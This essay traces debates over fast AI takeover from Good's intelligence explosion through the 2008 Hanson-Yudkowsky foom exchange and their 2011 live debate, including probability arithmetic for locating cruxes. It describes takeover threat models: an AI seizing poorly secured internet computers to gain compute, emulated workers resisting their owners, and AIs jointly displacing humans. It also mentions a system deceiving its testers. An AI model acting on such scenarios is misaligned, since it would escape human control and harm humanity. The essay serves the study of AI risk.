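# Debates over fast AI takeover, from 2008 to 2026: where each side located the disagreement

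## The fast takeover argument and what counts as a crux

A fast takeover is a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it gains control of the world before others can respond. People who argue about it call the burst of self-improvement "foom" and the whole period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff". The argument has run since late 2008, first on a shared blog and later in chat logs, bets and forecasting studies. In much of it, the two sides have been trying to find exactly where they disagree.

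Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of takeoff matters for what people should do now. In a slow takeoff, people see the change coming and can test systems somewhat weaker than humans. Governments have time to act, though no single actor is in charge. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning, and whoever builds the first system to take off controls what happens next. Researchers must work out how to make that system safe beforehand, without trial and error.

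Three people appear repeatedly in this debate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to arrive roughly as farming and industry did, through many innovations by many different contributors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks a single system could go from below human ability to far above it in a short time, and that by default it would not share human values. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), began arguing for a gradual takeoff in 2018, though according to Astral Codex Ten he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

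### From Good's explosion to a takeover

The root idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving humans.

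Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

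Good's argument starts from a machine far more intelligent than any human. It gives no reason to think that a machine of merely human ability would reach that level, and Good offered only a guess about that step. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, "fairly probably" twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation to support this. Much of the later dispute concerns the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines.

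Getting from the explosion to a fast takeover takes more steps again. Written out, the argument requires all of the following:

1. An AI becomes able to improve its own design, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. This is recursive self-improvement.
2. Returns do not fall off near the human level, so that each round of improvement goes on paying for the next until the system is well past us.
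3. The gains stay inside one project and do not spread to its rivals. The usual word for this is locality.
4. Greater ability turns into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.
5. The system's goals conflict with ours.
6. Nobody responds in time.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed most of them in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book of their 2008 posts. On returns, Yudkowsky argued that there is no reason to think human intelligence is a ceiling, and that human thinking has plenty of visible flaws, so a mind could get past human level just by correcting them. Hanson did not see how this followed. He said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Yudkowsky later tried to treat the question more formally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*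 (2013), as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

Whether anyone could respond in time depends partly on how fast the AI improves. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces Yudkowsky's definition of foom as a local jump in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But he also held that his argument would still work if foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. So the premise about response also depends on locality, because outsiders can find a project that leaks.

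The premise about goals does a different job. Drop it and there is still a takeover, though perhaps a welcome one. Yudkowsky's hoped-for outcome in 2008 was itself a foom, by an AI whose builders had guaranteed that its values would survive every change it made to itself. (Hanson thought many people would regard even that project as an act of war.)

All six premises must hold, so the probability of takeover is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Someone who gives every premise 76.5% gets a takeover probability of 20%, while someone who gives every premise 46.4% gets 1%. Their conclusions differ by a factor of twenty, although neither looks extreme on any one premise and no single premise accounts for the difference. If an experiment then showed that the first premise is true, their estimates would rise to 26% and 2.2%, and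 the gap between them would grow from 19 percentage points to 24.

The argument needs every step to hold, but Yudkowsky argued that the reasons for expecting a hard takeoff were to some extent alternatives, so one alone might be enough. He gave three reasons. Computers might do the research that makes computers faster. Humans are much more powerful than chimpanzees despite having very similar brain designs, so small differences in design must be able to produce large differences in power. And an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware, whereas human brains have only four times the volume of chimpanzee brains. If he is right, the early premises are more probable than they seem when listed as steps that must all hold, though his point supports the premise about goals much less.

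### Cruxes, and the arithmetic behind them

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux for both sides, so settling it would bring them together. The terms come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In its example, two people disagree about school uniforms. One favours them because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and would drop the idea if they did not have that effect. The other thinks this is wishful thinking but would favour uniforms if it were true, so the two can check whether it is.

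In the CFAR handbook version of *Double Crux*, Sabien lists Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind the technique. Under the theorem, two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Yudkowsky had appealed to the theorem at the end of the 2008 debate, but added that real people do not completely trust each other's reasoning or their own, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

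Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objected that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. A claim may be decisive for one person and not the other, or the two may agree on which way it points and differ over how much it weighs. This seems right, and probabilities make it possible to say how right in a given case. Write T for a fast takeover and C for some claim that might be a crux. Then anyone whose estimates are consistent must satisfy

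P(T) = P(C) × P(T|C) + P(not C) × P(T|not C)

where P(T|C) is the probability of a takeover if C is true. A disagreement about P(T) can therefore come from P(C), from either of the conditional probabilities, or from all three. C matters to a person when the two conditionals are far apart and neither answer is already near certain. (The forecasting studies of 2022 to 2025 turned this into scores for ranking cruxes.)

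Take two people, A and B, who give takeover 20% and 1%. Here are two ways they might have got there.

| | P(C) | P(T\|C) | P(T\|not C) | P(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, A | 50% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 20% |
| First case, B | about 1.3% | 39.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Second case, A | 50% | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| Second case, B | 10% | 8% | 0.22% | about 1% |

For the first case, let C be the claim that AI will soon write code that improves itself. A thinks C is 50% likely, and gives an estimate of 39.5% if C is true and 0.5% if it is false, which averages to 20%. B has the same conditionals but thinks C very unlikely, and so gets 1%. C is a perfect double crux because all of their disagreement is about it, and once they learn whether it is true, they will both move to 39.5% or both move to 0.5%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting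 Research Institute, uses a similar example, in which two groups disagree about when AI will write such code but agree on how dangerous that would be.

In the second case they also disagree about C, and C matters to both of them. A's estimate is half of 38% plus half of 2%, again 20%. B's is a tenth of 8% plus nine tenths of 0.22%, again about 1%. If C turns out to be true, A rises to 38% and B to 8%, so the gap grows from 19 points to 30 even though both have moved in the same direction in response to the same fact. As a ratio they are closer, since A's estimate was twenty times B's and is now less than five times. If C turns out to be false, they fall to 2% and 0.22%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.8 points.

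In the second case, before the answer to C is known, A gives C a 50% chance and so expects B's estimate to average about 4.1% afterwards. B gives C a 10% chance and expects A's estimate to average 5.6%. Neither expects their own estimate to move on average, since anyone who did would already have a reason to change it. Each therefore expects the gap to narrow because the other will move. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a convergent crux if two people will, in expectation, disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if they will disagree more. By that definition, C is a convergent crux in the second case, even though a "yes" would widen the gap between A and B.

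Lewis's asymmetry also appears in the figures Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate a fairly informative question, with existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 in place of T. A worried forecaster at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%; without it, the estimate rises to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to 3.37%; without it, the estimate falls to 0.41%. Both sets of numbers satisfy the identity, but the two events move the estimates in opposite directions and need not be related.

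### Converging on words, models and probabilities

Two people can move closer in the words they use, in their models of how things work, or in the probabilities they assign, without moving closer in the other two.

Disagreements over words are the easiest to resolve. CFAR tells people to define their terms first, because disagreements often disappear once the ambiguity is gone. Something like this happened early in the 2008 debate. On 16 November Hanson posted a list of factors that make one competitor pull far ahead of the others, and treated such dominance as the reason to worry about a competitor's "friendliness". Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, and that an AI more powerful than everyone else could still be friendly. Hanson reworded the post. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own, including how quickly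 a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement.

By that point they shared a vocabulary and part of a model, a list of what would make a lead larger or smaller. CFAR counts this kind of agreement as a gain. It regards finding a double crux as a success even before anyone settles it, because the two people now agree on what depends on what. In the first case above, A and B agree exactly on what follows from C.

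They are also 19 points apart. People can agree on what would follow from a claim and still disagree about whether it is true, and CFAR counts a difference between 60% and 90% confidence as a disagreement. Two days after the exchange about friendliness, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

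Two people can also come to agree on the probability of takeover while their models of how it would happen still differ. A might lower an estimate from 20% to 5% because governments have started to regulate AI, while B raises one from 1% to 5% after seeing a system deceive its testers. They could still disagree about nearly every step in the chain.

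## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about fast takeover for about a month from 12 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. On 18 November Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", which listed points he thought they agreed on. He wrote that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. People might build it by writing the program themselves, using a few big insights and many little ones, or by copying real human brains into computers. Long-term trends were some guide to the future, though not a strong one. He also thought they agreed that some people should already be thinking about how to make such machines friendly.

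Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which method would succeed first. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at under 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky replied that I. J. Good deserved the credit for the idea, and neither confirmed nor corrected the figure Hanson had attributed to him.

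A modest amount of evidence would be enough to move someone from 1% to 10%. Four independent observations, each twice as likely if Yudkowsky was right as if Hanson was, would raise a 1% estimate to about 14%.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate with a thought experiment about UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools, each of which helps to improve the others. Its managers plan to spend millions improving the tools, and to keep the improvements to themselves, until the company's costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and to consider what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate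 of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and he ran a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of people who make and use them. He asked why anyone should fear that a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would take over the world if nobody had reason to fear that Engelbart's team would.

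Yudkowsky's first reaction was "With a mouse?" After reading Engelbart's proposal, he gave a fuller answer using two hypothetical calculations. Suppose Engelbart expected better writing tools to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into operating the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%, because most of the work happens in parts of the brain that tools don't affect. Or suppose a company makes only 1% of the technical progress it uses. If it becomes 50% better at making progress, its overall progress speeds up by 0.5%. An AI that could also do the thinking would be different, he argued, because its improvements would apply to nearly all of the work that leads to the next improvement.

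Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, as Yudkowsky's figure implied. He also asked why Yudkowsky kept the word "recursive" for changes to the design of a mind, when many other inventions had made further inventions easier.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted the rule behind the second calculation, which is that a project's gain from improving itself depends on how much of its own progress it produces. That share was tiny for Engelbart. They disagreed about how large it would be for an AI.

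### Growth modes and leaks

Hanson based his own forecast on the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when a faster kind of growth had begun with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred from the gaps between them that another might already be due. He expected the transition to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month.

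An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and one that doubles every week grows more than a quadrillionfold. So Hanson expected enormous and very rapid change, but he expected it across the whole economy, with no single project pulling far ahead of the rest.

Hanson based this on who had gained from the earlier jumps. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals, and humans far outpaced all other animals, but the first farmers and the first industrial nations had far smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to how easily innovations leak to others. Useful genes are very hard to transfer between species, but people can copy each other's crops and machines. Shared standards make copying easier because they help people understand and use what leaks out.

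Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of jumps did not continue, and Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. The historical record alone therefore cannot support a figure of under 1% for a takeover by a lone AI. Even if a lone AI could take over only if the pattern broke, Hanson had to believe that its chance of doing so in that case was below 2% to 4%. The rest of his confidence had to come from his views about how minds work and how innovations spread.

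### Architecture against content

Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture (its general design) from its content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it holds). He thought a mind's capability comes mostly from its content. If so, a project that found a better architecture would not get far ahead of the others, because it would still have to build up content, which takes a long time unless projects share it.

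Hanson and Yudkowsky both argued from the work of one researcher, Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb to solve problems and others to improve those rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller, but then its improvements stopped leading to further improvements. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He then started Cyc, a project in which people enter commonsense knowledge by hand until the system knows enough to read and learn for itself.

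Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously the lesson that Lenat, its maker, drew from it. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc held almost no real knowledge, only words. He suggested replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Hanson pointed out that doing the same to a person would destroy their ability to hold a conversation.

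Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations for why Eurisko stalled lead to different predictions about self-improving AI. If Eurisko lacked content, as Hanson thought, a self-improving AI must first learn a huge amount, and other projects can learn the same things. If it lacked insight, as Yudkowsky thought, a project that found the right insight could get far ahead of all the others. One stalled program isn't enough evidence to decide which explanation is right.

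Hanson returned to the subject in a 2010 post, included in the book, that compared minds with cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, yet nobody worries that a theorist will discover the deep theory of cities, design a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work by getting a great many interdependent details right. Hanson thought that minds were similar, and that people would improve them gradually because nobody could know enough to redesign one from scratch.

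### Emulations, and Shulman's objection

Hanson thought that brain emulations were the more likely route. An emulation is a working copy of a particular person's brain, running on a computer. He thought reasonable projections put emulation two to six decades away, while most of the older AI researchers he knew thought hand-coded AI was many decades away.

In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups try to make a brain emulation once they can buy a 1% chance of success for less than a billion dollars. One group succeeds, perhaps a year ahead of the next, and starts cutting costs, which gets harder after the first large savings. Once emulated workers cost less than human ones, the group begins selling them for the income, even though selling makes leaks more likely. Emulations soon dominate the economy and some owners become extremely rich, but nobody takes over the world.

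Carl Shulman, who wrote two guest posts, argued that emulations could also lead to a takeover. Once it is cheaper to run a copy of an engineer than to hire one, the leading project no longer needs to find experts, only computers. A government could choose a few loyal people, test copies of them thoroughly, and then run millions of copies that all begin with the same aims. The copies could work on making emulations cheaper and faster, and each improvement would give the project more workers.

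Hanson replied that people who see every new technology as a total war can bring about the war they fear, and that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He also thought that early emulations would quarrel like other people, so copies would not form reliable cartels.

Shulman's best reply used Hanson's own scenario, in which emulations earn barely enough to live on and owners switch off whole groups of them when their skills go out of date. Shulman argued that either the emulations resist, in which case human owners may lose everything, or somebody has found a way to keep them obedient. But whoever can keep them obedient could also use them to take control of the world. Hanson listed milder methods of control, such as fitting their hardware with tracking devices or releasing new versions slowly so that rebels cannot coordinate. He denied that anything like this would lead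 to a world dictatorship. Shulman asked him for the probability that a secret government project with a six-month lead would succeed, and Hanson replied without giving one.

### Optimization power and the weak inside view

Yudkowsky wanted to measure optimization power, the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, rather than economic growth. If you shuffled the parts of a car at random, you would almost never get anything that could travel, so a process that reliably makes cars has a lot of optimization power. He measured it in bits. Finding a design that random search would hit once in a trillion tries takes about forty bits, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

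Natural selection and people both optimize, but Yudkowsky argued that for almost all of history, the products of optimization have not changed the process that made them. Evolution made cats, for example, and cats did not change how evolution works. The few exceptions include sexual reproduction, which changed evolution, and writing and science, which changed how people use their brains. Yet the brain itself has stayed much the same since the first farmers. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be different, because it would be improving the process that made the improvements.

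Yudkowsky gave several reasons why an AI's progress might suddenly jump. In what he called a cascade, one discovery leads to another quite different one, as farming led to writing. One insight can also make a whole class of problems easy, as calculus did. Or the AI might come across a store of resources. He imagined an AI that needed fifty years to make its planned changes, until it took over the poorly secured computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, those fifty years would become five, and the AI would have the extra computing power for every later improvement.

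Yudkowsky also argued that feedback can cross a threshold, and his example was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one further atom to split. In the Chicago reactor that average reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Enrico Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, which increased the intensity about 16,000-fold. As an example of feedback below the threshold, Yudkowsky imagined running a program that makes programs faster on its own code. If the first round gives a gain of 20% and each later round adds a fifth as much as the one before, the gains are 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on, and never add up to more than 25%.

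None of this let Yudkowsky calculate how fast an AI would improve, and he did not think he needed to. Engineers can compute a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they understand every part exactly. When a new case resembles many old ones, people do better with the outside view, which means predicting from the record of past cases. When the causes themselves are new, Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking through how those causes would work and drawing a rough conclusion only if nearly all the reasons support it. For example, he would not assume that computing power would keep growing at its usual rate once minds a million times faster than human engineers were designing the chips.

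### The dispute over vetted abstractions

Hanson denied that he was relying on surface resemblances while Yudkowsky looked at causes. He said that every comparison keeps some details and ignores others, and should be judged by whether it keeps the useful ones. Which details are useful depends on the purpose, since someone carrying a hammer cares about its weight, while someone hanging it on a wall cares about its colour. Hanson took his own concepts from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his own and few others had used them. In a later post, Hanson argued that because new theories are easy to invent, people should test them on familiar, nearby cases before applying them to distant ones.

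Yudkowsky answered that someone had to choose which events to group together, and that this choice largely determined the conclusion. Anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has already assumed most of the argument that AI will be like farming. He also pointed out that more than one theory can fit the same history, so we can't decide which theory to extend into the future just by checking that it fits the past.

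In June 2008, Hanson tested one of Yudkowsky's ideas against past events. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that the largest speed-ups in history came when the process of optimization itself changed. He found that perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fitted this claim, and he did not believe that writing could have caused the spread of farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. When the debate resumed in November, Yudkowsky replied that such changes were rare, that other innovations could also be huge, and that he had not thought of deriving predictions of that kind. Hanson wrote of Yudkowsky's abstractions, "I sure hope you have some data you can connect them to."

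Hanson's complaint is fair. If any kind of innovation can cause large speed-ups, then we can learn little from past speed-ups about what an AI would do by redesigning itself. But the economists' concepts have a similar weakness, because researchers tested them on economies in which the human brain stayed the same. The debate is about what happens when the brain, or whatever replaces it, changes.

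### The growth equations

Yudkowsky explained the mathematics of recursion with a bond. If someone buys a bond and spends the interest, the total they have received grows linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three, following y = m·t. If they use the interest to buy more bonds, the total compounds, following dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(m·t). He suggested that an AI's access to its own design would have a similar effect. Where progress once followed y = f(t), it would now follow dy/dt = f(y). He did not think solving such equations could describe a real AI, but they were his reason for not extending past trends.

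He made the case more vivid by imagining engineers who were themselves uploads, his word for emulated people, running on the chips they designed. Let y be the logarithm of chip speed. With human engineers, speed doubles at regular intervals, so y rises at a constant rate. With uploaded engineers, chips that run twice as fast let them do twice as much work in a day, so y rises in proportion to the speed, which is e^y:

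dy/dt = e^y

Moving the y terms to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant set by the starting speed. When t reaches C, y is infinite. Suppose human engineers would double chip speed every eighteen months. Once uploads take over, the first doubling takes about 13 months, because the engineers speed up as they go. The next takes 6.5 months and the one after that 3.25, and speed becomes infinite after 26 months. Yudkowsky said that he did not literally expect this curve. He was asking why anyone should expect the old curve to continue.

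Hanson objected that anyone can get a curve that rises to infinity by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of things speed each other up, and the result has usually been exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Putting diminishing returns into the model takes just one more number. Let y now be capability itself, and write

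dy/dt = y^k

where k measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. In the upload model, speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so k is 2. If y starts at 1 and k is not exactly 1, the solution is

y = [1 + (1 − k)t]^(1/(1 − k))

When k is above 1, this becomes infinite at t = 1/(k − 1). When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When k is between 0 and 1, growth never stops but is slower than exponential. In the table, one unit of time is how long the system would take to double if it kept growing at its starting speed.

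| k | Kind of growth | Time to grow a millionfold | Time to grow 10¹⁸-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slower than exponential | 1,998 | about 2 billion |
| 0.9 | slower than exponential | 29.8 | 621 |
| 1 | exponential | 13.8 | 41.4 |
| 1.1 | infinite at t = 10 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 2 | infinite at t = 1 | just under 1 | just under 1 |

Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". He argued that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and compared hitting that rate to flying through a keyhole. This equation does not support his claim. At k = 0.9, a millionfold improvement takes only about twice as long as it does with exponential growth, so progress does not flatline. The value of k matters far more for larger improvements. Growing a millionfold takes four times as long at k = 0.9 as at k = 1.1, but growing 10¹⁸-fold takes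 63 times as long. So the less an AI needs to improve to take over, the less it matters whether k is above or below 1.

Shulman had written almost the same equation for emulations. The stock of research grows at a rate h·e, where h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. As research accumulates, e rises. If e rises as the k-th power of the stock, this is the equation above multiplied by h. Ten times the hardware then speeds up the whole process tenfold but does not change k.

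Yudkowsky's evidence about k came from evolution. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on brains, and as far as he knew it had not run into diminishing returns by the time humans evolved. Hanson's evidence came from economies, which contain many feedback loops but have grown only exponentially for long periods, as though k were close to 1. Yudkowsky could reply that this was because human brains had stayed the same throughout. Neither had an example of a capable AI redesigning itself, and both could explain why Eurisko had stalled.

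### Who keeps the gains

At the end of November, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position and said the hardest part to believe was that an AI would improve so quickly, perhaps doubling in an hour, that the process would be over before other teams could catch up or react. The next day Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the word "fast" in his scenario, but that Hanson objected to "local".

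The advantage a project gets from starting early depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects improve in the same way and learn nothing from each other, but one starts earlier by a time L. If capability doubles in every period T, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a lead of one week, that factor is two if the doubling time is one week and about 10⁵⁰ if it is one hour. No ordinary amount of leaking between the projects would make up for the larger gap.

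The same arithmetic applies to Hanson's own forecast. He thought the first project to make an emulation might be a year ahead and that the economy would soon double every month or faster. A project that could grow at that rate on its own for a year would end up at least 4,000 times as capable as its nearest rival. Hanson could avoid this conclusion only if the leader's growth depended on everyone else's.

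Hanson had argued in a 1999 essay, which he quoted at length, that people have grown rich by depending on each other more and more. Futurists, he wrote, keep imagining self-sufficient space colonies, factories and machines, as if the future would resemble the small tribes in which humans evolved. A small isolated group may be more capable than such groups used to be, in his view, but it would be more capable still if it traded.

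Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of computing, where a programmer still has to buy chips and electricity. He thought it would become less true as technology allowed a project to "swallow" its own supply chain, first the manufacturing and then the research. In one of his examples, uploads run ten thousand times as fast as people, so fifty minutes is almost a year to them. A country that gets a 50% improvement in speed fifty minutes before its rivals might use that time to find two more improvements. He called the scenario unrealistic and said he was using it to show why such races would be unstable.

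Yudkowsky sorted technologies into three kinds. With some, nobody can pull far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With others, one project will dominate if everyone keeps secrets, but sharing prevents it. With the rest, one project will at some point be able to take over even if everyone has been sharing. He thought that nanotechnology was probably of the second kind and AI of the third. In his view, AI projects shared very little because their designs were so different, and success would depend more on insights that one group had and another lacked. Hanson expected AI developers to share standards and content as other industries do.

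Yudkowsky argued that AIs could displace humans even without locality. If many AIs improved at the same pace and traded their discoveries, humans still could not take part, because installing a better memory algorithm in a human brain would require extremely advanced technology. The AIs could compromise among themselves, take off together and, as Yudkowsky put it, "eat the biosphere". Locality therefore mattered much more to Hanson's conclusion than to Yudkowsky's. Hanson's estimate of under 1% was for a single AI and did not cover the chance that AIs as a group would displace humans.

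Hanson's answer to that danger rested on property and law. Emulations would rely on the same institutions as humans to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have reason not to destroy those institutions by killing or robbing humans. Shulman had already expressed doubt about this, writing that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the murder and expropriation of an unusually prosperous minority, as humans would be in Hanson's future.

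### What each named at the end

As Hanson began to wrap up in December, he said the real sticking point was locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. He asked readers to imagine many AI developers who share standards and content, in a field where AIs improve mostly by gathering more content. The field as a whole might grow very quickly, but it would be hard for one project to get far ahead. He therefore suspected that the disagreement depended on how powerful architecture is, and on how many architectural insights someone could find and how quickly.

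Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each of which doubled an AI's effectiveness and so helped it find the next, would improve it by a factor of about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). He thought this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. In a later post he guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario needed growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or "sixty doublings". Sixty doublings are only about eighteen orders of magnitude. The discrepancy hardly matters to his argument, but he also gave no calculation showing that a takeover needs either amount, or that a millionfold improvement is too little. For a project that already had the abilities of a good research team, a millionfold improvement might be more than enough.

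Yudkowsky located the disagreement in how Hanson thought about minds. He complained that Hanson's models treated emulations and AIs as black boxes, much like people but cheaper and more numerous, and not even faster, let alone smarter. Yudkowsky wanted to examine how minds work inside. He saw the human brain as something evolution had thrown together from neurons that fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while computer chips ran at two billion cycles a second. His complaint was partly unfair, because Hanson's emulation scenario did include minds running faster than ours. But Hanson had little to say about what would happen if minds became better at thinking.

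Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Sixty doublings in a week means one every 2.8 hours, which is far faster than anything Hanson thought possible. Sixty doublings in two years means one every twelve days, and Hanson himself expected the world economy to double every week to every month after the next jump. The two rates cannot be compared exactly, because one measures capability and the other economic output, but a two-year foom was within the range of speeds Hanson already accepted. They still disagreed about whether one project could keep that growth to itself.

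Hanson and Yudkowsky each conceded some points. Yudkowsky withdrew his claim that economists do not ask where discoveries come from after Hanson and another reader pointed him to research on the question. He accepted that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, without giving any one country a sudden advantage, and that his case against a gradual takeoff had "small conceivable loopholes". Hanson accepted that architecture can affect how fast a mind improves. He also agreed that if one AI could improve as quickly as Yudkowsky expected, and nobody could stop others from trying to build it, the only reasonable plan would be to build a friendly one first. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition in that case.

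These concessions mostly concerned what would follow if the other person were right. Neither announced a new probability that one AI would suddenly take over. In 2011, in the post quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still held that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks.

Hanson later described evidence that could change his mind. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, recorded that he wanted to see examples of single large innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him.

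## A live vote, a formal model and AlphaGo Zero, 2011 to 2017

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against it. The transcript in their book shows both of them reconstructing the motion's wording from memory as they began.

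The motion was much weaker than the claim that one AI will take over the world. Hanson said that about half of farming's spread came from the first farmers taking land, and half from their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Someone could expect the leaders in AI to do better than those farmers, and so vote for the motion, while still thinking a takeover very unlikely.

### A car or a city

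Hanson again compared a mind to New York. He asked the audience to imagine a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, and predicted that few people would move there. He said a city is good because it has lots of people doing lots of specific things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function, and said one might as well ask about the mysterious "forwardness" of a car. Hanson replied that the "betterness" of New York lay in thousands of little things. Neither man could show the audience which analogy fits a mind, but the choice largely settles whether one project could get far ahead, because one company can design a car and nobody can design everything that makes New York work.

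Yudkowsky guessed that understanding intelligence would take about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and was sure that it would take more than one and fewer than a thousand. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. He said that one team might have thirty that its rivals lacked, but the rivals would have thirty of their own.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on some points during audience questions. One man asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, would let someone take over the world. Hanson had no doubt that it would, and thought that an object the size of a phone probably would too. He and Yudkowsky also agreed that faster progress makes it more likely that one project will get ahead, if all other speeds stay the same.

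Hanson then described a case that fitted Yudkowsky's worries better. A brain emulation is useless if it is only almost right, but as capable as a person once it works. If computing is already cheap when someone solves the last technical problem, the first group to do so can run a great many emulations at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. In this scenario, the chance of a sudden lead depends on the order in which technologies mature, which people can study without agreeing about the nature of minds.

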